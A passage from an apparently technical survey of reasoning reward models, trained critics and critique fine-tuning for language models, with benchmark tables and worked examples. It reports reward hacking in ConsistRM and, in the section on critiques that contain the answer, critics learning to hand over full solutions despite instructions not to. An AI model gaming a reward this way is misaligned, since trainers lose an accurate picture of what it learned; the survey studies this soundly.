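| RM-R1, 32B | Average of three benchmarks | 77.4 | 81.2 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | RewardBench | 90.4 | 91.2 |
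| Think-RM, 8B | RM-Bench | 68.3 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Average of four results | 68.6 | 69.9 |

Reasoning helped on average in every case, but the comparisons somewhat overstate its benefit. RM-R1 and Think-RM were also trained on reasoning written by more capable models, while the models they were compared with in the table were not. The averages also include some losses. DeepSeek's scalar model beat DeepSeek-GRM by 66.7 to 59.8 on a set of questions with verifiable answers, where one would expect reasoning to help most. Reasoning probably improves a judge when the judge can work through the question correctly, and a scalar model can sometimes learn to recognise correct answers without reasoning.

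### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict can reinforce bad reasoning. When there are only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses is right half the time. A judge can also be right for a false reason. It might reject "17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398" on the grounds that 17 × 20 is 350, when the actual error is that 17 × 4 is 68, not 58. The verdict is correct, so GRPO reinforces the whole assessment, including the false statement.

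RM-R1's showcase example has this problem. Two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and RM-R1 gives accuracy the most weight and prefers the second list, which matches the label. One reason it gives is that vision loss, which appears in the first list, is not a typical symptom. But sickle-cell disease can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and doctors recognise vision problems as a symptom. Training on the verdict alone would give this judgment full reward.

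Distillation can introduce a similar fault. The models that wrote RM-R1's training examples were shown the winning answer and had to justify it, so the judge learned from arguments written to support a known conclusion. When Liu and colleagues told DeepSeek-GRM's starting model which answer was best, its critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Removing the critiques written without this hint reduced the judge's performance more than removing those written with it.

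Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, reward the reasoning as well as the verdict. They use 12,000 preference pairs for which people had written critiques and 48,000 that have only a label. From the human critiques, a helper model learns to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A second helper checks the judge's critique against the list and marks each point as covered, missing or incorrect. If m points are covered, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's quality is

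q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or about 0.67. An error lowers the score more than an omission does. The judge's total reward is 1 + λq if its verdict is correct, where λ sets the weight of the critique, 0 if the verdict is wrong, and −1 if the output is in the wrong format. Li and colleagues gave no credit for a critique with a wrong verdict because they feared that the judge would otherwise learn to write plausible critiques regardless of whether its verdicts were correct.

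The list of key points also helps when every sampled verdict is wrong and GRPO has no signal. The judge then revises one of its assessments using the list and the marks, without being told which answer won. If the new verdict is correct, the revised assessment replaces the original in the group, giving GRPO a correct assessment to reinforce.

On seven benchmarks, a judge built on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged 70.3% with this method and 67.4% with ordinary GRPO. The reward for critique quality also reduced the share of the judge's correct verdicts that came with an unreliable critique from 25.8% to 17.1%. However, this measure counts a critique as unreliable if it shares too little with the human one, so a sound argument that the human didn't think of would also count as unreliable.

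Li and colleagues also used the judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy. It scored 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with the EnGRICH judge and 40.5% when trained with the judge that had learned from verdicts alone. The policy never received the critiques, so better reasoning by the judge could have helped it only by improving the verdicts.

Human critiques are expensive, so *ConsistRM* (2026) uses no human feedback and instead rewards a judge for critiques that are consistent with one another. It reports average gains of 1.3 and 1.6 points on two models. But consistent critiques can still be wrong, since a judge can repeat the same mistake. One variant led to reward hacking, in which the judge became overconfident in wrong tokens and its outputs grew more alike.

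### The cost of reasoning

The main objection to these judges is the amount of computation they require, and comparing answers in pairs adds to it. If a judge writes 1,000 tokens per comparison, about what Think-RM uses for ordinary requests, the 32 matches in the WebInstruct experiment add up to 32,000 tokens for one question. Voting multiplies that total again. Yu and colleagues list longer inference time among Critic-RM's limitations, and it matters more in reinforcement learning than in a one-off evaluation because the policy can't be updated until its rewards are computed.

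Hybrid judges are designed to reason only when needed. Wu and colleagues trained one model to judge in a fast mode and a reasoning mode. In the fast mode, the first token it produces is its verdict, A or B. The system then checks how far apart the probabilities of A and B are, and how much probability went to other tokens. If both checks indicate low confidence, it adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which the model has learned to treat as a cue to reason step by step. The thresholds are the average confidence values on training examples that the fast mode judged correctly.

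With 8 billion parameters, the fast mode averaged 77.6% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The hybrid matched the slow mode at 84.3% and used 22.5% fewer tokens, but it still needs far more compute than a scalar model. The token reduction was smallest where judging was hardest: 39.1% on RewardBench, 22.3% on RM-Bench and 6.2% on JudgeBench. Training a policy on difficult problems would therefore benefit least from the hybrid. The hybrid also can't correct mistakes that the fast mode makes with confidence, because it doesn't reason about those cases.

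### Use by model developers

Several developers use judges that reason before scoring for at least part of their training, despite the extra computation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes two judges that check solutions to mathematics problems against a reference answer, each trained on about 800,000 examples. In manual spot checks, the judge that gave only a score was right 84.4% of the time and the judge that reasoned first was right 98.5% of the time, so the company used the second for reinforcement learning. The reference answer makes this task easier than judging an essay.

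For open-ended requests, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) has the model compare its own answers in pairs, using written rubrics. The company keeps training this judge on tasks with verifiable rewards, hoping the improvement carries over to tasks without them.

DeepSeek moved in the same direction. In April 2025, Liu and colleagues still listed using DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning as future work. By December, the company's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) described a generative reward model for general tasks, with a separate rubric for each prompt. In Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a prompted language model scores answers that have a reference to compare them with, and a scalar model trained on human preferences scores those without one. Developers thus use the two kinds of judge for different tasks, and use rules where they can.

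All these systems use the critique only to produce a score and never show it to the policy, but critiques can also help a model correct flawed answers. Yu and colleagues tested this by giving critiques to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and asking it to make the corrections. It reached 74.3% accuracy with critiques from the better of two Critic-RM versions, compared with 67.0% using critiques from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without further training.

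## The case for written critiques that say what to fix

Developers train judges like RM-R1 to reach the right verdict, so if their critiques also help repair an answer, that is a by-product. A third approach rewards a critic when another model uses its critique to write a good revision. The argument for this approach is that a critique, unlike a score, can identify what to change.

### Rewarding the critic for the next answer

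The training loop has four steps:

1. The answering model receives a question x and writes an answer y₀.
2. The critic reads both and writes a critique c.
3. The answering model reads the question, its answer and the critique, and writes a refinement y.
4. A rule or a judge evaluates the refinement, and the result R(y) becomes the critic's reward.

In most of this research the answering model stays frozen and only the critic learns. Xie and colleagues state the critic's objective as the expected reward of the refinement, averaged over the critiques it might write:

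J(θ) = E [ Σ_c Q_θ(c | x, y₀) Σ_y π(y | x, y₀, c) R(y) ]

Q_θ is the probability that the critic, with parameters θ, writes critique c, and π is the probability that the answering model then writes refinement y. The expectation E averages over the questions and first answers in the training data.

Suppose the critic responds to "340 + 58 = 398" in one of three ways. With probability 0.2 it writes "17 × 4 is 68", which leads to a correct refinement 90% of the time. With probability 0.5 it writes "check your arithmetic", which works 40% of the time. With probability 0.3 it approves the answer, which never works. The expected reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 = 0.38. Training can raise this to 0.9 by making the first critique more likely, without anyone labeling it as the best one.

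The drawback is that the score is noisy. With a single refinement, "Check your arithmetic" scores 1 or 0 largely by luck, with a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Averaging over N independent refinements divides the variance by N but multiplies the compute by N.

### From helping people to helping models

Early models trained to critique wrote for human readers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to write critiques that would help human labellers find flaws in answers. The labellers found more flaws of every severity with its help, although the largest increase was in minor flaws. They edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques they used.

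Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) had a model criticise its own answers against written principles and revise them, then trained the model on the revisions. But *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) reports that in both projects, the largest model did better when asked to revise its answer directly than when it worked from its own critique. One proposed explanation is that larger models make mistakes that are harder for them to find.

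RL4F trained a separate 770-million-parameter critic to write critiques of outputs from GPT-3, which was over 200 times larger and stayed unchanged. It first trained the critic to imitate example critiques, then used PPO to reward it for how closely GPT-3's revised output matched a reference.

In one test, GPT-3 put lists of words in alphabetical order and got 63.7% of them right on its own. Advice from the critic trained only to imitate examples lowered its accuracy to 38.9%, in part because the examples described artificial errors that GPT-3 did not necessarily make. After reinforcement learning, the critic's advice raised accuracy to 66.1%, but the fixed instruction "Improve the answer" did almost as well, at 65.9%. Accurate critiques raised accuracy to 75.9%.

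In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train CriticGPT, a bug-finding critic that was again meant to help people. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that did not exist, because people can discard a false criticism. A model that receives the same criticism may follow it.

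### Learning from program tests

CTRL, the method of Xie and colleagues, applies the loop to programming, where tests can check every refinement. The critic and the answering model start from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Xie and colleagues instruct the critic to give constructive feedback but no direct solutions.

Few critiques from an untrained model lead to a successful revision, so reinforcement learning would have little to reinforce at first. CTRL therefore starts by running each program against its tests and giving the critic a hint based on the results. The hint calls for brief praise if the program passes every test and a fresh start if it fails every test. If the program fails only some tests, the hint gives the input, the expected output and the actual output. The critic writes a critique using the hint, then learns to reproduce that critique without the hint.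 In the second stage, reinforcement learning with GRPO compares eight critiques of the same program by whether the revised programs pass.

The first stage, supervised training, achieved little on its own. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the answering model solved 7.88% without a critic. With the supervised critic, 3.52% of programs went from wrong to right, but 3.03% went from right to wrong. Reinforcement learning raised the share of repaired programs to 4.73% and cut the share of broken ones to 0.85%, so the success rate reached 11.76%. An untrained critic matched that rate only when it had access to the test results.

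Making correct answers wrong matters even more when critique and revision repeat. Suppose each round keeps a correct answer correct with probability a and fixes a wrong one with probability b. If these rates stay constant, the share of correct answers approaches b / (1 − a + b). Xie and colleagues simulate a strong critic with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 and a weak one with a = 0.7 and b = 0.15. By this formula, the strong critic's answers would level off at 75% correct and the weak critic's at 33%.

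Five rounds with the CTRL critic raised success on CodeContests to 16.24%, compared with 12.48% when GPT-4o was the critic. The CTRL critic also helped a stronger model than the one it trained with, raising GPT-4o from 20.61% to 25.45% over five rounds. But on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, it helped GPT-4o less than the untrained Qwen critic did. One round raised GPT-4o's success from 32.32% to 33.39% with the CTRL critic and to 35.36% with the Qwen critic. CTRL's advice could also lead to slow programs. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of the solutions it guided ran out of time, compared with 10.54% without a critic.

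### Critiques for answers that no rule can check

Tests can't say whether a summary or a piece of dialogue has improved. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, use a judge instead. Their method, RCO, defines the utility of a critique as the share of refinements that the judge prefers to the original answer, with ties counting as half:

CU(c) ≈ (1/M) Σ PS(y_j, y₀), for j = 1 to M

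PS is 1 if the judge prefers refinement y_j, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. RCO samples five refinements for each critique. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, compares each refinement with the original twice, with the order reversed the second time. Six wins, two ties and two losses across these ten comparisons would give the critique a utility of 0.7.

RCO collects four critiques of each answer in advance and sets a target for how much more or less likely each should become. The target ratio is exp(CU / β), where CU is the critique's utility and β controls the size of the change, divided by the average of that quantity over the four critiques. With β = 1 and utilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the best critique should become 1.32 times as likely as before and the worst 0.72 times as likely. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the actual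 and target ratios.

The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama critic on dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code, with GPT-4 as the judge. RCO raised the average utility of its critiques from 75.8% to 84.3%. These figures overstate how much critics help, because the answering models scored 72.6% when they revised their work without one. The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, are firmer evidence because the answers can be checked. The answering models averaged 42.1% at first, 54.4% after revising alone, 58.1% after revising with the untrained critic and 71.0% with the RCO critic.

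Yu, Xiang and colleagues also trained a critic on a judge's preferences between critiques, without considering the revisions those critiques led to. Human evaluators preferred RCO's critiques to this critic's by only 8.5 percentage points, but preferred them to those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without critique training by 50.5 points. Yet RCO's lead in the quality of the revisions was about 20 points in both comparisons. The preference-trained critic wrote more appealing critiques than the Llama model, but they did not lead to better revisions. It often gave thorough analysis but vague suggestions. When a critique is written for another model, ratings of the critique are therefore a poor substitute for checking that model's revisions.

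### Good verdicts and useful advice

A critic needs two abilities. Discriminability is how accurately it tells correct answers from incorrect ones, and helpfulness is how much its critiques improve the model's refined answer. The critique "398 is wrong" is accurate but does little to help the model fix its answer. A critic with poor discriminability might help the model fix 398 but also lead it to change a correct answer of 408.

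A model can learn to judge answers accurately without learning to give useful advice, as Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *RefCritic*. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 critiques from a larger reasoning model. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but its critiques raised the answering model's success rate only from 14.4% to 15.0%. In many critiques, the model reached the right verdict by superficial reasoning or located an error without saying how to correct it.

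RefCritic therefore rewards both abilities:

reward = R_j + λR_r

R_j is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. R_r is the share of eight refinements that reach the right answer, but it counts only when the original answer was wrong and the critic rejected it. If the critic rejects 398 and six of the eight refinements reach 408, the reward with λ = 1 is 1.75. Because refinements take a lot of compute to generate, Tang and colleagues trained for 600 steps with λ = 0, then 300 with λ = 1.

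The Qwen model's success rate on the 2025 AIME rose to 18.5% after the first phase and 21.2% after the second. With the verdict reward alone in the second phase, it reached 19.6%, so the refinement reward accounts for only 1.6 of the 6.8 points gained overall. With a stronger reasoning model, the second phase raised the success rate by 1.2 points on the 2025 AIME and lowered it by 0.7 on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning on verdicts seems to have produced most of the improvement. It encouraged longer analysis, and better verdicts also protect correct answers from harmful revisions, because the answering model revises only the answers that the critic rejects.

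Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, approached the problem from the other side and asked what happens if a critic earns rewards only for refinements. They tracked the accuracy of its verdicts and of the refined answers, together with the rate at which wrong answers became right and the rate at which right answers became wrong. They tried three rewards on grade-school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

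- The refinement reward is 1 if the refined answer is correct.
- The difference reward subtracts the correctness of the original answer from that of the refinement.
- The correction reward is 1 for repairing a wrong answer, but only 0.2 for keeping a right one right.

The refinement and difference rewards produced conservative critics, which protected correct answers but fixed few wrong ones. The similarity makes sense because a critique can't change the original answer, so both rewards rank critiques of the same answer identically. The correction reward produced an aggressive critic, which fixed more wrong answers but did not reduce how often it made correct ones wrong. With each of the three rewards, the critic's verdicts improved on one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and got worse on the other.

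For example, suppose an answer is 70% likely to be correct, the critic can't tell whether it is, and any revision has a 50% chance of being correct. The refinement reward favours approval, because approving gives a 70% chance of a correct final answer and revising gives only 50%. But a critic that approves everything never learns to repair anything. Under the correction reward, approval earns an average of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, while asking for a revision earns 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.22, even though it makes a correct final answer less likely.

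Critique-RL deals with this by training the critic to judge first. In stage one, the reward is 1 for a correct verdict. In stage two, the reward is 1 for a correct refinement plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, and a KL penalty keeps the critic close to the stage-one model. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the final critic's verdicts were 85.2% accurate, compared with 71.4% for a critic trained with CTRL's method. Accuracy after refinement was 58.4%, compared with 53.9% with CTRL's method.

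Ablations with the 3-billion-parameter model suggest that each part contributes a little. Accuracy after refinement on MATH was 48.6% with the full method, 47.6% without stage one and 45.9% without stage two. With both stages but no verdict reward or KL penalty in stage two, it was 47.3%. The critic remained ahead even when an outside checker supplied the verdicts, so learning to judge also improved its advice.

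The table compares critics trained only to imitate example critiques with the same critics after reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages of correct answers after one round of critique and refinement.

| Critic | Test | No critic | Supervised critic | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL4F, 0.8B | Alphabetical order | 63.7 | 38.9 | 66.1 |
| CTRL, 32B | CodeContests | 7.9 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
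| RefCritic, 14B | AIME 2025 | 14.4 | 15.0 | 21.2 |
| Critique-RL, 7B | MATH | 45.7 | 51.8 | 58.4 |

A critic adds computation every time it is used, and the same computation could be used for more attempts at the question. In Critique-RL's experiments, a majority vote over K rounds of answer, critique and refinement worked better than a vote over 3K independent answers. At least for these small models, adding critiques and refinements helped more than adding attempts.

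### Advice in the middle of a task

Language models increasingly work as agents, which solve a task in many steps by searching, calling programs or talking to a customer. A critique of the finished work may come too late. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) introduced Caddie, a critic that advises the agent while it works.

During training, the researchers stop the agent at a random step. The critic reads the work so far and writes 16 different critiques, each with an analysis and advice for the next steps. The agent continues once from each critique, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if that attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. This requires no example critiques and no separate reward for verdicts. In an unfinished task, it may be unclear whether a step is right or wrong anyway, since a search that finds nothing can still rule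 something out. After training, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

The main test was MuSiQue, whose questions require an agent to combine facts from two to four passages. A Qwen3 agent with 4 billion parameters succeeded on 21.56% of the questions alone and 46.88% with a Caddie critic of the same size. With advice from Kimi K3, a much stronger model without Caddie's training, it reached only 29.13%. Caddie's advantage over Kimi K3 was smaller when the agent had to search Wikipedia instead of 20 supplied passages. The agent then succeeded on 10.38% of questions alone, 19.19% with Kimi K3's advice and 21.13% with Caddie's.

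The same critic helped agents it had never trained with. With the supplied passages, it raised Kimi K3's success from 38.56% to 51.00%, while advice from an untrained copy of Kimi K3 lowered it to 30.19%. With Wikipedia search, the three new agents gained between 0.8 and 6.2 points. A critic trained on the Wikipedia version also raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen agent's success on simulated retail customer service tasks from 50.31% to 58.12%. On DeepDive, a difficult web-search test, the Wikipedia-trained critic made almost no difference to the larger agent, and the critic trained on supplied passages reduced that agent's success by about four points.

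The most useful advice depended on the agent's habits. On DeepDive, the 4-billion-parameter agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence and benefited most from suggestions for further searches. The larger agent often kept searching after it had found the answer and benefited most from being told to stop and answer.

Training the agent directly worked slightly better than giving it a critic, and combining the two worked better still. On MuSiQue, direct training raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's success to 49.69%, compared with 46.88% for the original agent with a critic. Once the directly trained agent had stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained a new critic to advise it, which raised success to 63.56%. The critic trained for the original agent raised it only to 51.69%, so advice can go out of date as an agent learns, which is one reason to train the two together.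 The 63.56% also reflects extra training and more computation on each task, and the experiment doesn't show how a scalar judge choosing between several attempts would have compared.

### When the critique contains the answer

Caddie's reward has a loophole on tasks that a model can solve in one pass. The critic can most reliably get a correct refinement by writing out the whole solution for the answering model to copy. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained critics on step-by-step mathematics, the critics increasingly did this after a few hundred training steps.

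GRPO encourages such copying. Suppose that, averaged over several refinements, a critique containing a correct solution earns a reward of 1, two hints earn 0.6 and 0.4, and a critique containing a wrong solution earns 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.36, so the advantages are +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. The update reinforces the correct solution five times as strongly as the better hint. If the answering model always copies, a correct solution earns the maximum reward of 1, and no hint can earn more. The critic then learns to solve problems, and the answering model contributes almost nothing.

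The other methods share this incentive whenever they reward correct refinements. CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, and Tang and colleagues filtered RefCritic's supervised data to remove critiques that might give away the solution. These precautions affect the critic's initial behavior, but they don't change what reinforcement learning rewards. One of CTRL's published critiques contains no code but lays out a complete algorithm in five steps, which a competent programmer would only need to translate into code.

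Copying is harder, though still possible, in tasks that require tools, because the critic can't supply a passage that hasn't been retrieved yet. In one DeepDive example, the agent had already found the evidence and Caddie told it the exact title to return, although the critic's MuSiQue prompt had included an instruction not to answer questions. In customer-service examples, it specified which function to call and what values to enter. This was often good advice, but the critic was choosing the next action for the agent to carry out.

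Even when a critique supplies the solution, the critic still has to judge whether the original answer needs changing, since replacing every answer would also replace correct ones. Such a critic can also improve a model whose weights are unavailable, as RL4F did with GPT-3. But better answers after refinement can't show that the critic has learned to explain errors. Neither can success with other models, since any capable model can copy a solution. A better test is to have the trained critic answer the questions alone. If it does as well as the critic and the other model together, the critique was only passing along the critic's own answer. That would be a failure for someone who wants an adviser, but it would also suggest that practice at criticising answers might teach a model to solve the problems itself.

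## The case for making critique the training task

The fourth approach drops the separate critic and trains the policy itself to write critiques. Wang, Yue and Chen introduced this method in *Critique Fine-Tuning* (CFT) in January 2025.

Wang, Yue and Chen contrast critique fine-tuning (CFT) with reward models and critics, which assess another model's work from outside. Even Critique-out-Loud writes critiques only to estimate a reward. In CFT, the policy itself learns to write critiques. After training, it answers questions in the ordinary way, without a critique or a second attempt. Wang, Yue and Chen compare learning from critique to human learning, in which people analyse and criticise answers as well as copying them.

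### A different target for the same training

Let x be a question, y an answer that may be wrong, y* a good answer and c a critique of y. The two methods then have these objectives:

Supervised fine-tuning: maximise log P(y* | x)

Critique fine-tuning: maximise log P(c | x, y)

For 17 × 24, y* would be "340 + 68 = 408". CFT instead puts the question and the faulty answer "340 + 58 = 398" in the prompt and raises the probability of a critique such as "17 × 20 is 340, but 17 × 4 is 68, not 58. Conclusion: wrong." The policy doesn't learn to write the faulty answer, which is only context, but it does learn to predict "68", so a critique can teach some of the same arithmetic as a worked answer.

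CFT is still supervised fine-tuning, so someone has to write the critiques, and training reinforces a mistaken critique as strongly as a sound one. (Reinforcement learning can teach the same task by rewarding correct verdicts instead.)

### The experiment with 50,000 critiques

The questions came from WebInstruct, a dataset that language models extracted from educational websites. About 65% of it is mathematics, and nobody had checked the answers. Wang, Yue and Chen took 50,000 questions with their answers and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain whether each answer was correct. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, so the training data include both critiques that confirm an answer and critiques that find an error.

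For comparison, the researchers built three imitation datasets of the same size. One had the original WebInstruct answers, one had only original answers that GPT-4o judged correct, and one had new answers written by GPT-4o. They trained three 7-billion-parameter base models on each dataset for one pass. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
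|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Original answers that GPT-4o approved | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Every model improved when trained to critique the original answers, though training to imitate those answers had made them all worse. CFT also beat training on the best imitation dataset by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. After CFT, the Qwen2.5-Math model improved outside mathematics too. It scored 6.49 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, compared with 5.38 after training on GPT-4o's answers.

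Some of the results are based on very few questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, and the Qwen2.5-Math model led by two problems on each. Its largest lead was on Minerva-Math, where it scored 42.3% compared with 25.7% for the model trained on GPT-4o's answers. Without that benchmark, its average lead would be 4.7 points instead of 6.7.

The researchers also used scores on MATH-500 to choose which checkpoint of each model to report. MATH-500 is a sample from the test set of MATH, one of the six benchmarks, so this somewhat inflates the MATH scores, including those of the imitation models. Without MATH, CFT still leads the best imitation dataset by 2.1, 9.0 and 6.6 points, so the choice of checkpoint doesn't explain the result.

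### What the gains depend on

Wang, Yue and Chen varied the ingredients of CFT one at a time, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

- Weaker teacher: critiques from the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave an average of 52.0%, compared with 57.1% for critiques from GPT-4o.
- Shorter critiques: critiques about as long as ordinary answers gave 55.2%, so extra text accounts for little of the gain.
- Source of the answers: critiques of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself gave 55.1%.
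- Other question sets: CFT scored 53.3% on MetaMathQA and 53.2% on NuminaMath, while imitating the answers in those sets gave 37.5% and 47.3%.
- Adding ordinary data: mixing the critiques with 50,000 high-quality worked solutions lowered the score to 54.8%. Training on the critiques first and the solutions afterwards lowered it to 51.6%.

The results on other question sets suggest that CFT is less sensitive than imitation to the quality of the answers. Its advantage was smallest on NuminaMath, which had the best answers to imitate. Wang, Yue and Chen suggest that the score fell after adding worked solutions because the two objectives conflict, but training on the solutions alone gave only 49.7%, so the solutions may have been less useful training data.

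The quality of the critiques matters more, as the weaker teacher shows. Even among GPT-4o's critiques, the researchers found inaccuracies in about 20% of the 50 they read. In one published case, a student is asked for the roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5 and answers (−5 ± i√4191)/86. GPT-4o approves the answer after inventing some arithmetic. Multiplying the equation by 5 gives 43x² + 25x + 28 = 0, so the roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86. The researchers' printed correction is also wrong, because it fixes the −25 but keeps an earlier error under the square root.

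### Six hundred critiques of one problem

A follow-up paper, *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025), reduced the training data to a single problem. Ten open models wrote 100 solutions to the problem, and seven stronger models critiqued each one. After filtering, 600 critiques remained.

Training on these critiques took about 5 GPU hours and raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 27.3% to 42.2%. Training it to imitate 600 correct solutions to the same problem, written by the same seven teachers, lowered the average to 22.9%. Imitating solutions to all 40,900 problems in the collection raised it only to 28.9%. Critiquing solutions from a variety of models seems to help, since the average reached only 37.6% or 38.7%, depending on the model, when one model wrote all the solutions instead of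 ten.

One problem can't teach much mathematics, so the training probably brings out abilities the model already has. Results on logic puzzles also suggest this. Training on critiques of one problem about causes raised accuracy on other such problems from 24.0% to 41.5%, and on ambiguous sentences from 5.0% to 25.0%.

This makes the choice of model important. In an independent evaluation that Wang, Nie and colleagues cite, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 32.2% without any training, which reduces the gain from 14.9 points to 10.0. They also cite a finding that even random or incorrect rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math models but not Llama models. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model they trained gained 4.2 points from the critiques. They report mixed results on models that already reason well.

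The published example of a training critique is wrong. The problem asks for a wind speed V, and the solution correctly reaches V³ = 2048, which makes V about 12.7, but then gives 12. The critique checks this answer by computing 1728 × 4 / 256, gets 32 instead of 27, and calls the solution "completely correct". The researchers had filtered out incorrect critiques, but evidently missed this one. If such examples are common, the gains can't depend on every critique finding the real error, and practice at working through varied solutions step by step may be enough to produce them.

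### The distillation objection

GPT-4o is much stronger than the models trained on its critiques. The gains might therefore come from distillation, with critiques as just one way to transfer the stronger model's knowledge.

Two comparisons suggest that distillation alone does not explain the gains from critique training. Training on GPT-4o's critiques beat training on its own answers to the same questions, with the same number of examples, by 3.5, 11.8 and 6.7 points on the three models. Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, slightly more than the 50.4% from GPT-4o's answers. If distillation were the only cause, the stronger teacher's answers should have given the better result.

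But the imitation baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be. Wang, Yue and Chen used the same training settings for every dataset, and they replaced the original answers with GPT-4o's without filtering out its mistakes. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) revisits four comparisons between supervised fine-tuning and other distillation methods. Tuning the supervised baseline separately raised its scores by 1.3 to 6.9 points, and keeping only the teacher's correct answers changed them by a further −0.8 to +7.0 points. Those experiments used different models and tasks, but improvements of that size could erase CFT's lead on DeepSeek-Math-7B and much of its lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

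An earlier method, *Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024), also includes a test for distillation. GPT-4-Turbo checked solutions step by step and, when it found an error, wrote a new ending from that step onwards. The researchers kept a critique of a wrong solution only if the new ending reached the known answer. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the critiques and new endings, and had it critique its own solutions to produce more training data.

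Zheng and colleagues compare this model with one trained on correct solutions written by GPT-4-Turbo. They report that the Critic-CoT model scores 57.8% against 48.0% on MATH-500 and 93.3% against 90.7% on GSM8K, but it reaches those scores by repeatedly critiquing and refining its answers. When it answers directly, it scores 57.6% and 91.7%, so its lead hardly changes on MATH-500 but falls from 2.6 points to 1.0 on GSM8K. The comparison model also learned from only one solution to each problem, whereas Critic-CoT could use critiques of several.

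In their ablations, the new endings contributed more to the improvement than the critiques did. The Llama model scored 50.4% on MATH-500 before any training, 52.8% when answering directly after training on critiques alone, and 55.4% after training on the new endings alone. Those endings are partial solutions written by GPT-4-Turbo or by the model itself, so they are closer to ordinary imitation data than the critiques are.

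### Critiques against corrected actions

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of the distillation objection. A student model acts as an agent in customer service and online shopping tasks, and an expert model reviews each step. When a step is wrong, the expert writes a critique and gives the action the student should have taken. The researchers can then train on either the critique or the corrected action while keeping the expert, the attempts and the mistakes the same.

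They did this for four students on two sets of tasks. In all eight cases, the student trained only on critiques did better than the student trained only on corrected actions, by 5.0 points on average. Much of this lead comes from one student on the shopping tasks, which scored 54.8% when trained on critiques and 37.1% when trained on corrected actions. The average lead in the other seven cases was 3.1 points. Training on the critique followed by the corrected action gave the best result in six of the eight cases.

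But these critiques can contain a lot of information about the right action. The expert saw the reference actions and the criteria for success, which the student never saw. When the expert lacked this information, the students' success fell by 7.5 points on average. The expert also had it when writing the corrected actions, so the comparison between critiques and corrected actions is fair, but the critiques' value came largely from the expert's information about what the task required.

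Zeng and colleagues also tried ordinary distillation, in which the student imitates the expert's complete attempts. On customer service, this beat the combined training by 3.8 and 1.7 points for two of the three students, but did 7.0 points worse for the third. For the first two, an even mixture of both kinds of data worked better than either alone, unlike in the earlier result with worked solutions. On the shopping tasks, students trained by imitation succeeded less than 20% of the time, worse than before training, because they kept searching and never bought anything. Training on critiques therefore worked better than training on corrections of the same mistakes, but not always better than training on good examples.

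### Learning from self-written critiques

If a model trains on critiques it wrote itself, distillation from a stronger model can't explain any gain. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model answers mathematics problems and then critiques its answers. The researchers fine-tune the model on only the critiques that reach the known correct answer, a method they call self-critique fine-tuning. For comparison, they train the same model on an equal number of its own correct solutions.

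The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests and one science test. The models are smaller ones that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning.

| Model | Before training | Own solutions | Own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
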